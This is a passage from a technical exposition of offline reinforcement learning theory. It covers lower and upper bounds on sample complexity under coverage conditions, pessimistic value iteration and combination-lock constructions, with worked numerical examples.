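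Online algorithms also achieve this rate. UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017, estimates the transition probabilities from all data so far, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, and follows the policy that looks best under these optimistic values. Xie and colleagues cite it as finding an ε-optimal policy within about H³SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Such guarantees originally held only when the number of episodes was large. According to Chen and colleagues, later work on a related algorithm called MVP removed this restriction, and its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any number of episodes. For MDPs with finitely many states and step-dependent transitions, H³SA/ε² is therefore the number of episodes online learning needs in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

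An offline learner with a suitable log needs about as much data as an online learner. If the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random in the hard MDP, it visits each bandit exactly as often as an online learner would and takes the right action in one visit out of A on average. Xie and colleagues calculate that C* is then at most A. Their offline rate of H³SC*/ε², which holds for small enough ε, becomes H³SA/ε², which matches the online rate up to logarithmic factors.

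The embedded-bandit bound alone therefore shows no gap between offline and online learning. A gap requires an instance where an online learner can reach the bandits more often than they appear in the log. For example, the instance can place all of them behind a first action that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

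## How the coverage of the data enters the bound

Yin and colleagues obtained their offline lower bound by adding a starting state before the hard MDP. Every episode begins in this state, where one action leads into the hard MDP and the other leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. The behaviour policy rarely takes the action that leads into the hard MDP, so few logged episodes reach a bandit. An online learner identifies the dead end after a few episodes and enters the hard MDP from then on.

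### A gate in front of the bandits

The behaviour policy takes the useful action with probability ½d_mSA, where d_m can be anything up to 1/(SA). Behind the gate, it picks every action with equal probability. In a log of n episodes, about ½nd_mSA pass the gate, and these are split evenly among the S bandit states and the A actions in each. Dividing by SA leaves at most about nd_m/2 records for any one action in any one bandit, so the minimum occupancy is of order d_m.

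From here the argument is the same as without the gate. Each record contributes a divergence of about 2τ²/H, which makes nd_mτ²/H in total. The right action stays hidden until this total is of order 1, so the learner needs about H/(d_mτ²) episodes. As before, τ has to be of order ε/H for the mistakes to add up to ε. Substituting this value gives a lower bound of order

H³/(d_m ε²).

The good and bad states must also have an occupancy of order d_m at every step. An episode leaves its bandit state with probability 1/H per step, so with a long horizon, episodes would initially visit the good state less often than any bandit state. Yin and colleagues avoid this by starting a fraction 1/S of episodes in the good state and another 1/S in the bad state. These episodes contain no information about the bandits.

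Suppose H = 10, S = 10, A = 4 and d_m = 10⁻⁴. The behaviour policy then opens the gate once in 500 episodes on average. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the offline formula gives 10⁹ episodes and the online formula, H³SA/ε², gives 4 × 10⁶. Yin and colleagues state their theorem for ε below about 0.007, so these figures only illustrate how the two requirements scale. The ratio of offline to online episodes is 1/(d_mSA), which is 250 here. At the largest permitted d_m, 0.025, the gate opens in half of the episodes on average and the two formulas give the same number.

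The offline learner can easily learn from its log that it should open the gate, but not which actions to take afterwards, because only two episodes in a thousand contain any evidence about them.

### Evaluating every policy at once

Yin and colleagues were mainly interested in off-policy evaluation, estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. They asked how much data an estimator v̂ needs to be accurate for all policies at once. This matters when someone uses the data to choose a policy, since an estimate that is reliable for a policy fixed beforehand may not be reliable for one chosen because its estimate was high.

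The lower bound for learning carries over to this problem. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimated value and π* an optimal one, so that v̂(π*) ≤ v̂(π̂). Then

v* − v(π̂) ≤ [v* − v̂(π*)] + [v̂(π̂) − v(π̂)] ≤ 2 sup over π of |v̂(π) − v(π)|.

If the estimator were within ε/2 of the true value for every policy, π̂ would be ε-optimal. An estimator this accurate with far fewer than H³/(d_mε²) episodes would therefore give a learning algorithm that the gate argument rules out.

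Evaluating a single fixed policy takes fewer episodes, about H²/(d_mε²) by an earlier result of Yin and Wang. For a fixed policy, the estimation errors at different steps are about as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel. A search over all policies can find one for which nearly all the errors have the same sign, which accounts for the extra factor of H.

Plug-in planning, the simplest method for learning, matches the lower bound up to logarithms. It counts how often each transition occurred, averages the rewards, and plans backwards through the estimated MDP as if the estimates were exact. Let N be the number of records for the least-covered pair, which is about nd_m. At each step, the error in the estimated future value is about √(Var/N), where Var is the variance of the next state's value. Over an episode, these variances add up to at most H², because the total return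 lies between 0 and H. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the H errors therefore add up to at most √(H³/N), and setting this equal to ε gives H³/(d_mε²) episodes. A cruder analysis that bounds each error by H/√N would give H⁴ instead of H³.

This guarantee covers the policies that are nearly optimal in the estimated MDP, which is all that learning requires. The 2020 paper's upper bound for all deterministic policies at once is larger by a factor of S.

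### Covering only the optimal policy

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound in terms of C* instead of d_m. Their MDPs are discounted, and their data consist of N records from state-action sampling.

The hard instance consists of S/4 copies of a four-state MDP adapted from Lattimore and Hutter. Each copy has a waiting state, a decision state, a good state that gives reward 1 per step, and a bad state that gives no reward. The process spends about 1/(1−γ) steps in the waiting state, one step in the decision state, and about 1/(1−γ) steps in the good or the bad state before the cycle repeats. In the decision state, the first action leads to the good and bad states with equal probability. The second leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, and the adversary chooses the sign separately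 for each copy.

The adversary also picks the sampling distribution. In each decision state, the adversary gives the second action only 1/C* of the occupancy it would have if an optimal policy always took it. Most of the remaining probability goes to one isolated state with no reward and no exit, so most of the data can be useless even though the coverage ratio is still C*.

Decisions are rare, so each decision state has an occupancy of order (1−γ)/S under the optimal policy. Among N records, about N(1−γ)/(SC*) show the uncertain action in a given copy, and each contributes a divergence of order δ². The learner can find the signs only once N is of order SC*/((1−γ)δ²). A wrong choice costs about δ/(1−γ), since the good state pays for about 1/(1−γ) steps. To make this cost equal to ε, the adversary sets δ to about (1−γ)ε, and the bound becomes

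SC*/((1−γ)³ε²)

records. Rashidinejad and colleagues make the argument rigorous with Fano's inequality, applied to at least e^(S/32) assignments of signs, any two of which differ in a fixed share of the copies.

When a policy generates the data, the log cannot contain states that are unreachable from the start, but a gate can have the same effect. Suppose the behaviour policy opens a gate with probability p and then picks uniformly among K actions in each bandit, one of which is right. An optimal policy always opens the gate and takes the right action, so C* = K/p. The learner needs about H³SK/ε² episodes in which the gate opens, so it needs about H³SK/(pε²) = H³SC*/ε² episodes in all. In the earlier example, p = 1/500 and K = 4, so C* is 2,000 and the formula gives 2 × 10⁹ episodes. This agrees with the d_m formula up to a factor of two.

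### Logs from a nearly optimal policy

When C* is close to 1, the requirement changes form. The full theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues puts the worst-case shortfall with N records at no less than the order of

S/((1−γ)²N) + √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)),

up to the largest possible shortfall of 1/(1−γ).

At C* = 1, every record shows the optimal policy's choice, and only the first term remains. The learner can then go wrong only in states missing from the log. A state with probability q is missing from N records with probability about e^(−qN), so it adds about q × e^(−qN) to the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state. This contribution is largest at q = 1/N. With S such states, the total is of order S/N. Halving ε therefore doubles the data required instead of quadrupling it.

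The second term arises because C* limits how much of the log can differ from optimal behaviour. The log contains each state-action pair at least 1/C* times as often as the optimal policy visits it, so at most a share 1−1/C* of the records can come from other behaviour. For C* between 1 and 2, the adversary starts a share C*−1 of the episodes in the copies with hidden signs and the rest in a state with no decisions to make.

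The fast rate requires almost perfect data, with C* very close to 1. The second term overtakes the first once C*−1 exceeds S/((1−γ)N). With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and a million records, this happens at C* = 1.0001. Above that threshold, the number of records required grows as 1/ε² again, although it is smaller than it would be with a factor of C* in place of C*−1.

### When the learner may also explore

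In the gate argument, the learner can use only the log. Xie and colleagues consider a learner that has a good behaviour policy and can also explore. They show that in the worst case it needs at least as many samples as offline or online learning, whichever needs fewer, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The construction again uses the MDP without a gate. Let K be the smaller of A and C*, with C* rounded down. The adversary places the right action of every bandit among the first K actions, and the behaviour policy picks uniformly among those K. The behaviour policy therefore gives each right action at least 1/K of its optimal occupancy, so the coverage ratio is at most C*. The learner knows the behaviour policy exactly and can run it or any other policy, but it can infer from the behaviour policy only that actions K+1 to A are not worth trying.

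The rest of the proof is the same as for the ungated bound. The learner has at most n/S visits to each bandit on average and now has to share them among K actions instead of A. For C* ≥ 2 and ε up to 1/12, this gives a lower bound of order

H³S × min(C*, A)/ε²

episodes. The table applies the formulas to the earlier numbers (H = 10, S = 10, A = 4, ε = 0.1), again without constants.

| Learner | C* = 2 | C* = 100 |
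|---|---|---|
| Offline, H³SC*/ε² | 2 million | 100 million |
| Online from scratch, H³SA/ε² | 4 million | 4 million |
| Lower bound with exploration and a known behaviour policy | 2 million | 4 million |

At C* = 2, the offline learner needs half as many episodes as an online learner that starts with no data, because the behaviour policy excludes two of the four actions in each state. At C* = 100, it needs 25 times as many as the online learner. The theorem of Xie and colleagues implies an offline lower bound only for C* up to about A, so the figure of 100 million in the table comes from the gated version.

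As in the bandit case, the offline learner cannot tell from the log whether the behaviour policy covers an optimal policy, so its advantage at C* = 2 depends on assuming this coverage.

The bound also requires the behaviour policy to cover the optimal policy throughout the episode. If coverage holds only for the first part of an episode, hybrid algorithms that combine logged and new data can do better than algorithms that use only one of the two.

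### Pessimism and the matching algorithms

Plug-in planning needs enough records of every relevant pair, so it can fail badly when only C* is bounded. Suppose a bandit log has 1,000 pulls of an arm that gives reward 1 with probability 0.6, and a single pull of each of ten arms that give reward 1 with probability 0.3. C* is 1.01, so the log is close to ideal. But with probability 97%, at least one of the ten bad arms gave reward 1 on its only pull, and its average of 1 exceeds the good arm's average of about 0.6. In an MDP, planning makes this worse because it searches all policies for the one with the highest estimate, and rarely visited pairs have the largest overestimates.

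The pessimistic rule for bandits avoids this mistake. If it subtracts 2/√m from the average of an arm with m pulls, the good arm scores about 0.54 and a bad arm with one lucky pull scores −1. Value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB) applies the same idea to an MDP. It works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning, but subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from the estimated value of each state-action pair before choosing the best action.

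With high probability, the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, so the returned policy is at least as good as its pessimistic estimate. The algorithm chose this policy because no other had a higher pessimistic estimate, so the optimal policy's estimate cannot be higher either. The optimal policy's estimate falls short of its true value by at most twice its penalties, which gives

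shortfall ≤ 2 Σ d*(s, a) b(s, a),

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy and the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. Penalties on pairs that the optimal policy never visits do not appear in this sum, so poor coverage there does no harm.

With a penalty based on the variance, b is about √(Var/(nμ(s, a))), where μ(s, a) is the behaviour policy's occupancy and is at least d*/C*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is then at most

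√(C*/n) × Σ √(d* Var) ≤ √(C*/n) × √(HS) × √(H²) = √(H³SC*/n).

The optimal policy needs only one action per state and step, so the sum has HS terms and A does not appear. The factor H² again bounds the sum of the variances over an episode. Setting the result equal to ε gives H³SC*/ε² episodes, the same order as the lower bound.

It took several papers to prove this for a complete algorithm. The original VI-LCB of Rashidinejad and colleagues used a penalty that ignored the variance, and their guarantee required SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records, a factor of 1/(1−γ)² more than necessary. The episodic version that Xie and colleagues analysed needs H⁵SC*/ε² episodes. One of the two extra factors of H comes from the penalty, and the other from splitting the log into H parts to keep the estimates for different steps independent.

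Xie and colleagues removed both factors with an algorithm called PEVI-ADV. It uses a variance-based penalty and makes a rough estimate of the value function from a third of the log. Only the correction to this estimate requires splitting the data by step, and because the correction is small, having less data for it adds little error. The guarantee is H³SC*/ε² episodes plus a second term of H^5.5 SC*/ε, which is negligible only for ε below about H^(−2.5). In the example with C* = 2, the second term is about 63 million episodes, against 2 million for the first. PEVI-ADV's guarantee therefore does not show that offline learning needs fewer episodes than the 4 million of online learning at that accuracy.

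Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the second term by proving that a version of VI-LCB with variance-based penalties needs H³SC*/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for every ε up to H. Their formula has H⁴ instead of H³ because they count transitions rather than episodes.

Li and colleagues also replace C* with a clipped version that caps the optimal policy's occupancy at 1/S before taking the ratio. Suppose the optimal policy visits one pair in every episode and the behaviour policy visits it with probability d_m. Then C* is 1/d_m, and the requirement in terms of C* is H³S/(d_mε²), which is S times what plug-in planning needs. Clipping reduces the ratio for this pair to 1/(Sd_m), which removes the extra factor of S. They also prove a lower bound in terms of the clipped coefficient, and it matches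 their algorithm's guarantee up to logarithms.

| Method | Coverage measure | Episodes, without logarithms | Accuracy at which it matches the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in planning (Yin and colleagues) | d_m | H³/(d_mε²) | Small ε |
| Episodic VI-LCB (Xie and colleagues) | C* | H⁵SC*/ε² | None, H² too many |
| PEVI-ADV (Xie and colleagues) | C* | H³SC*/ε² + H^5.5 SC*/ε | ε up to about H^(−2.5) |
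| VI-LCB with variance-based penalties (Li and colleagues) | Clipped C* | H³SC*/ε² with clipped C* | Every ε up to H |

All four methods estimate the transition probabilities first and then plan. According to Chen and colleagues, model-based methods like these are now known to be statistically optimal for offline data, online learning and simulators, even when data are very scarce. It is not yet known whether model-free methods, which estimate values directly and need less memory, can match them in every regime.

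None of the pessimistic algorithms requires C* as an input. VI-LCB's shortfall also shrinks faster with N on near-expert logs, without any adjustment to the algorithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order S/((1−γ)⁴N) when C*−1 is at most about 1/N. When C* is above this range but still close to 1, their upper bound contains C* where their lower bound has C*−1. They conjectured that VI-LCB matches the lower bound, having proved this for contextual bandits, in which an episode has one step and the state varies at random.

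Imitation is a less reliable way to use a near-expert log. For C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a contextual bandit in which copying the most frequent action in each state leaves a shortfall of at least C*−1, however large the log becomes. The behaviour policy is optimal in most states, but its most frequent action is wrong in a share C*−1 of them. A pessimistic learner corrects these choices because it also uses the rewards.

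### Easier instances

The worst-case rate comes from replacing the variances and occupancies in the penalty sum with their largest possible totals. If we leave them as they are, the result is an instance-dependent bound, a shortfall of order

Σ d*(s, a) √(Var(s, a)/(nμ(s, a))),

which is small when the environment is predictable wherever the optimal policy goes. An algorithm that Yin and Wang published in 2021 has a guarantee of this form plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/n. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the remainder amounts to about H³/(d_mε) episodes.

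The two-shift machine introduced at the start is an easy instance in this sense, because randomness never affects the return of its optimal policy, "gentle, then hard". A gentle shift always leaves the machine good, and wear after the last shift no longer matters. Every variance in the sum is therefore zero, leaving only the remainder. For the cautious operator's log, with d_m = 0.02 and C* = 5.6, the remainder is about 400/ε episodes, compared with 90/ε² from the worst-case formula. At ε = 0.01, that is 40,000 episodes instead of 900,000, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't have to know the wear probability precisely, because uncertainty about it only lowers the pessimistic estimate for starting hard.

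### When the average return is not the goal

In medicine or finance, a policy with a good average may still have unacceptable bad outcomes. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the upper and lower bounds to objectives that take risk into account. An optimized certainty equivalent replaces the mean of a random return X with

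sup over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a concave utility function. If u(t) = t, this is the ordinary mean. Another choice gives conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes.

Wang and colleagues measure coverage with the same C* and again use pessimistic value iteration. The new quantity in their analysis is the steepness of the utility function, which limits how much estimation errors can grow over an episode. The steepness is 1 for the ordinary mean and 1/α for conditional value-at-risk, so 20 when only the worst 5% of outcomes count. For the entropic risk measure, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, it can grow exponentially with the horizon. They analyze both risk measured at each step and risk measured once on the total return, and they describe their lower bounds as the first for offline learning with such general risk measures.

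### Who chose the behaviour policy

The gated MDP illustrates Xiao and colleagues' objection to bounds in which the adversary picks the behaviour policy. Its behaviour policy takes the useless first action in 499 episodes out of 500. A more sensible choice for someone who had to fix the policy in advance, knowing nothing about the MDP, would be to take each first action with equal probability. Half the episodes would then pass the gate, and about 8 million episodes would be enough instead of a billion. The gate argument therefore does not show that passive data collection is inefficient in itself.

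The bounds also take the level of coverage as given. A uniformly random policy achieves d_m = 10⁻⁴ in some MDPs, while in others no policy can visit every reachable pair that often. The formula H³/(d_mε²) does not distinguish between these cases.

The objection is weaker for people who must work with an existing log, who are the usual users of offline learning. A hospital's records reflect what its doctors believed at the time, and a treatment they gave to one patient in 500 is as rare in the records as the useful action at the gate. The lower bounds imply that no general-purpose method can make up for such poor coverage by analysing the log more cleverly. Since existing algorithms match these bounds up to logarithmic factors, a large improvement has to come from better data or from further assumptions about the MDP. Anyone who can still choose the behaviour policy needs to know how much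 coverage a policy fixed in advance can guarantee when the MDP is unknown.

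## Exponential cost when the data-collecting policy is fixed in advance

When the MDP is unknown, a behaviour policy fixed in advance can guarantee very little coverage. Xiao and colleagues prove this for a designer who knows the number of states and actions, the horizon and the starting state, and who picks the behaviour policy, the length of each episode and the learning algorithm before the adversary picks the MDP. On some MDP, finding an ε-optimal policy then takes at least on the order of

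A^u/ε² episodes, where u = min(S−1, H).

Online learning has a sample complexity of only about H³SA/ε². Xiao and colleagues have in mind fields such as healthcare and education, where stakeholders must approve a data-collection plan before it starts. They say that exponential sample complexity was to be expected when the data-collecting policy is fixed in advance, but that they knew of no published proof.

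### The combination lock

The hard MDP is a combination lock, a chain of H states plus a trap. In each chain state, the right action leads to the next state and every other action leads to the trap, where the episode earns nothing more. The sequence of right actions is the code. The only nonzero reward comes from taking the right action in the last chain state. This reward is random with variance 1, and its mean is +2ε in one world and −2ε in the other, so the chain ends in a small bandit problem.

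The best achievable value is 2ε in the first world and 0 in the second, where the best policy leaves the lock shut. A policy that opens the lock at least half the time loses at least ε in the second world, and one that opens it less often loses more than ε in the first. To lose less than ε in both worlds, the learner therefore has to find out the sign of the final reward.

The adversary sees the behaviour policy before setting the code. In each state, it picks the action that the behaviour policy takes least often as the correct one. With A actions, that action has probability at most 1/A, so a logged episode follows the whole code with probability at most A^(−H).

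Only these episodes contain any information about the final reward. Each one contributes a divergence of (4ε)²/2 = 8ε², so a log of m episodes contributes at most 8ε²m/A^H. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the larger of the two error probabilities is at least ¼ exp(−8ε²m/A^H). To push it below δ, the learner needs more than

A^H × log(1/(4δ))/(8ε²)

episodes. If there are too few states for a chain of length H, the adversary uses a chain of S−1 states, since the trap takes up one. This is where the minimum in the exponent comes from.

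The code is the same in both worlds, so a learner who knew it would need just as many logged episodes. The log lacks evidence about whether opening the lock is worthwhile.

A more elaborate plan would not help either, whether it switches between policies on a preset schedule or uses a policy that remembers earlier steps of the same episode. An episode can follow only one of the A^H possible codes, so the probabilities of following the different codes add up to 1. Some code is therefore followed with probability at most A^(−H), averaged over episodes. The designer can only do better by changing the plan after seeing earlier episodes.

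The idea goes back to a remark in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015). In their lock, one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start, and only the last state may give a reward. They pointed out that a behaviour policy with a fixed minimum chance of going back takes exponentially long to reach the end, so any method needs exponentially many episodes to evaluate the policy that always moves forward. They gave no formal proof and discussed only the evaluation of a known policy. Xiao and colleagues credit the remark as their inspiration and extend the argument to finding a good policy.

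### An online learner on the same lock

Suppose there are four actions, ten steps and eleven states, ten of which form the chain. There are then 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 codes, and a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random opens the lock about once in a million episodes. For ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the lower bound is about 21 million episodes.

An online learner can find the code one state at a time. It tries actions in the first state until one of them avoids the trap. In later episodes it repeats that action and searches the second state in the same way. Transitions are deterministic, so one try shows whether an action is right. The learner tries at most three wrong actions in each of the ten states, so it opens the lock after at most 30 failed episodes, or 15 on average if the code is random.

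The learner then has to find out whether the final reward has mean +0.2 or −0.2. With normally distributed rewards, about 68 openings are enough for an error probability of 5%. The whole task takes about 100 episodes.

| Chain length, with four actions | Logged episodes per opening, uniform policy | Most failures before an online learner opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 30 |
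| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 60 |

An online learner sees after every step whether it is still on the chain and can return to the same point in the next episode, so the number of episodes it needs adds up across states. With offline data, the number multiplies across states because the logging policy has to choose the right action at every step of a single episode by chance.

The online figure agrees with a general guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that seeks out untried actions by assuming they are highly rewarding. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) includes a proof that R-MAX finds an optimal policy within SAH steps when transitions are deterministic. Here that is 440 steps, or 44 episodes, excluding the repeated openings needed to average out a noisy reward.

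Live interaction alone is not enough, however. The common ε-greedy exploration rule takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the combination lock to show that ε-greedy's regret can be exponential in the horizon, although the rule works tolerably well in bandits. Until the first reward arrives, nothing guides an ε-greedy learner back to the furthest state it has reached.

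Whitehead (1991) had found a similar problem in Q-learning, a method that updates its value estimates after every step. If all estimates start at zero, the learner wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. When random actions are more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. Whitehead also showed that with a critic who comments on individual actions, this time grows at most linearly with the number of states. In the lock, a learner that explores systematically gets similar feedback from seeing the trap.

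### When records can start in any state

The number of records needed is no longer exponential under state-action sampling. The designer can spread the records evenly over the example's 44 state-action pairs, so one record in 44 shows the right action in the last chain state. About 3,000 records then contain the 68 observations of the final reward, and the code can also be identified from them.

| How the learner gets data on the ten-state lock | Data needed for ε = 0.1 and 5% error |
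|---|---|
| Online, extending the code state by state | About 100 episodes |
| State-action sampling, all pairs equally likely | About 3,000 transitions |
| Episodes from a uniform behaviour policy | About 70 million episodes |

For discounted MDPs in general, Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound for state-action sampling of order

SA × log(1/(4δ))/((1−γ)³ε²)

records, for algorithms that return a memoryless policy. The designer again moves first and picks the sampling distribution. Some pair then has probability at most 1/(SA), and the adversary hides the uncertainty there. The pair belongs to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it, and the adversary slightly raises or lowers the probability of staying when the learner takes that action.

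One record of this pair contributes a divergence of order (1−γ)³ε², as in the paired-state MDP of Chen and colleagues with 1/(1−γ) in place of H. A log of n records contains at most about n/(SA) such records, so n must be at least of the order given in the bound.

Plug-in planning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) proves this for a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair the learner queries. Xiao and colleagues apply the result to a log with the same number of records for every pair, since the learner can fix those queries in advance.

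Passive data collection can require exponentially many samples because the policy has to reach states by acting in an MDP whose transitions are unknown. A designer who can collect samples directly from any state avoids this requirement, even without adapting to the data.

The coverage bounds in terms of d_m and C* still hold here. With a uniform behaviour policy, the lock has C* = A^H when the optimal policy opens it. Xiao and colleagues add that no choice of behaviour policy can rule out such poor coverage in advance.

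### Better behaviour policies and good starting points

Xiao and colleagues also show that the uniform policy is the best choice in the worst case. For any other policy, the adversary builds the chain from the states with the least likely actions. The factor A^u then becomes the product of 1/π(a|s) over those states, where a is the least likely action in state s. Suppose there are four actions, and the policy takes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The adversary can then choose a code that avoids the 70% action in all ten states, and the log will contain about one opening in 10 billion episodes, compared with one in a million under the uniform policy.

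This result applies to a designer who knows nothing about the MDP. If the designer knows the right action in seven of the ten states, a policy that takes those actions and randomizes elsewhere opens the lock on average once in 4³ = 64 episodes. The exponent is the number of decisions that the designer cannot narrow down.

A behaviour policy with near-optimal value may not help. Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential bound still holds when the behaviour policy is 2ε-optimal on every MDP in the class and the learner only has to halve that gap to ε. In the lock example, opening the lock gains at most 2ε, so even a policy that almost never opens it is 2ε-optimal.

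This is consistent with the fast rates for near-expert logs, because those rates require C* close to 1. A policy can have nearly optimal value and still almost never visit the states where it could be improved. So a hospital's records may not be enough to improve its current treatment policy, even if that policy performs well.

With discounting, the length of the lock depends on the required accuracy ε. The final reward now has mean +1 or −1, but the delay before it arrives reduces its value to about 2ε. If there are enough states, the lock can be about log(1/(2ε))/log(1/γ) steps long, and the lower bound is exponential in this length. For γ = 0.9 and four actions, halving ε adds between six and seven steps and multiplies the bound by about 9,000, compared with a factor of 4 for the finite-horizon bound.

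### How much data is enough

This exponential amount of data is also sufficient when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. A uniform behaviour policy takes any given sequence of t actions with probability A^(−t). Its occupancy of a state-action pair at step t is therefore at least A^(−t) times that of any other policy, so the all-policy concentrability is at most A^H.

From this, Xiao and colleagues derive a guarantee for plug-in planning of order

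S³A^(min(H,S)+2)/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and the same for a pessimistic algorithm. They prove it for discounted MDPs and say that the argument carries over to a fixed horizon. With H in place of 1/(1−γ), it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of S³A²H⁴, which is about 200 million in the ten-step example, ignoring constants. The authors acknowledge that they could not close the gap.

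The C* guarantee from later work by Li, Shi and colleagues closes most of this gap. Under a uniform behaviour policy, C* is at most A^H, so their version of VI-LCB needs about H³SA^H/ε² episodes. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H³S, which is 11,000 in the example.

The guarantee is less secure when the horizon is much longer than the number of states. In that case, Xiao and colleagues cap the occupancy ratio at A^S, arguing that the uniform policy is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it throughout. The two differ when an episode returns to a state, because the uniform policy draws a new action on each visit. Suppose there are two states, and in the first, one action stays and the other leaves for good. A policy that always stays is still there after 20 steps, but the uniform policy is there in only about one in a million episodes. The ratio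 is therefore about a million, while the cap is 4.

A variant of the lock shows that this affects the result. In this variant, the right action in each chain state advances the episode only with probability q and otherwise leaves it in the same state, while wrong actions still lead to the trap. A policy that always takes the right action gets through if it has enough time. A uniform policy gets past each state with probability q/(A−1+q), which is close to q/(A−1) for small q. With a long horizon, the adversary can set q to about 2(S−1)/H, and the number of episodes needed then grows as H^(S−1). For ten chain states that is the tenth power of H, while the published guarantee grows only as the fourth power. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for all long horizons when transitions are random. The cap on the exponent is valid for deterministic transitions, because the shortest path to any reachable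 state has at most S−1 steps.

### When the exponent stays small

Xiao and colleagues stress that offline learning is tractable if either S or H is fixed, and requires exponentially many samples only when both are large. The sticky lock is consistent with this, because the number of samples it requires is polynomial in H for any fixed S, though the degree of the polynomial rises with S.

Their qualification about S applies only when transitions are the same at every step. If transitions can change between steps, two states are enough to require the full exponential number of samples. The agent stays in the first state as long as it has followed the code, and the second state is the trap. The right action in the first state differs from step to step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that any fixed policy fails on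 such an MDP. The number of samples needed is then of order A^H/ε² for every S of at least 2.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how often a learner must revise its policy. Their learners run one policy for a batch of episodes before changing it. To achieve regret of order √K over K episodes, up to a polynomial factor in S, A and H, they need at least order H/log_A K batches, plus a very slowly growing term that is needed even in bandits. The lock makes the first term plausible, because K episodes of random actions get through only about log_A K unknown steps. With four actions and 1,000 episodes, that is about five steps per batch.

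Many MDPs are also easier to explore at random than a combination lock. If two of the four actions in each chain state led onwards, random actions would reach the end of a ten-state chain once in about 1,000 episodes instead of once in a million. Liu and Brunskill (2018) look for conditions under which random exploration of an MDP is efficient, and give the combination lock as a case where it takes exponentially long. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues concerns the worst MDP, so a designer with good reason to believe that mistakes are recoverable may need far less data.

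### No horizon at all

If the goal is the long-run average reward per step, no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues modify the lock so that the last chain state leads only with probability p to a permanent state, which the process never leaves, and otherwise back to the start. The reward in that permanent state has an unknown mean of either +2ε or −2ε per step.

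A policy that knows the code repeats it until it succeeds, and the delay does not affect its long-run average reward. A fixed behaviour policy almost always falls into the trap first. With four actions and a three-action code, an episode of uniformly random actions has only about a p/63 chance of ever reaching the reward state. The adversary can make p arbitrarily small, so no log size is large enough for every MDP. A finite horizon or a discount factor prevents this by making very late rewards irrelevant.

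Finite guarantees are possible if the data cover the right states. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) assumes a given number of independent records for each state-action pair and excludes MDPs with permanent traps like the one in the lock. Its pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of order √(S × span/m), up to logarithmic factors. The effective size of the dataset is m, and the span measures how much the starting state can affect total reward under the target policy, beyond its long-run average.

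For each state, the number of times the log must contain the target policy's action is about m multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there, plus a fixed extra amount. The extra amount depends on how long the policy takes to reach a central state from the worst starting point. This extra amount is required even for transient states, which the policy eventually leaves for good. Zurek and colleagues prove that even unlimited data is not enough if it covers only the states where the policy spends its time in the long run. In the modified lock, for example, the optimal policy ends up in the reward state forever, and records from that state alone do not show how to get there.

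### Locks with states the learner cannot recognize

State-action sampling makes the lock easy because the learner can tell the states apart and keep a separate estimate for each. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies a harder setting, in which the learner sees rich observations generated from hidden states and has to choose from a given class of policies. The learner can interact online and also start episodes from a reset distribution, which gives it access to states deep in the MDP.

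The paper's lock has √H blocks of √H steps each, with the same hidden binary key in every block. From the ordinary starting state, guessing the key takes a number of episodes exponential in √H. The paper proves that learning the optimal policy remains inefficient with reset access, even under a coverage condition on the reset distribution. Direct access to states therefore removes the exponential cost when the learner can list the states one by one, but may not when the learner has to generalize across observations.

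Xiao and colleagues note that an MDP with finitely many states is a special case of a linear model, in which every state has its own feature. Their exponential bound therefore also applies to linear value functions, with the number of features d in place of S. In this special case, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the designer can sample any state-action pair, but for general linear features, Zanette's 2021 lower bound is exponential in d even with that kind of sampling.

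## Linear value functions: well-spread features are not enough

A sample complexity that grows with the number of states is of little use when almost every state is new. No two patients have identical records, and a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state learns nothing from one patient about another. Features let it generalize. They describe each state-action pair by d numbers, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and dose, and a linear model then assumes that

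Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ.

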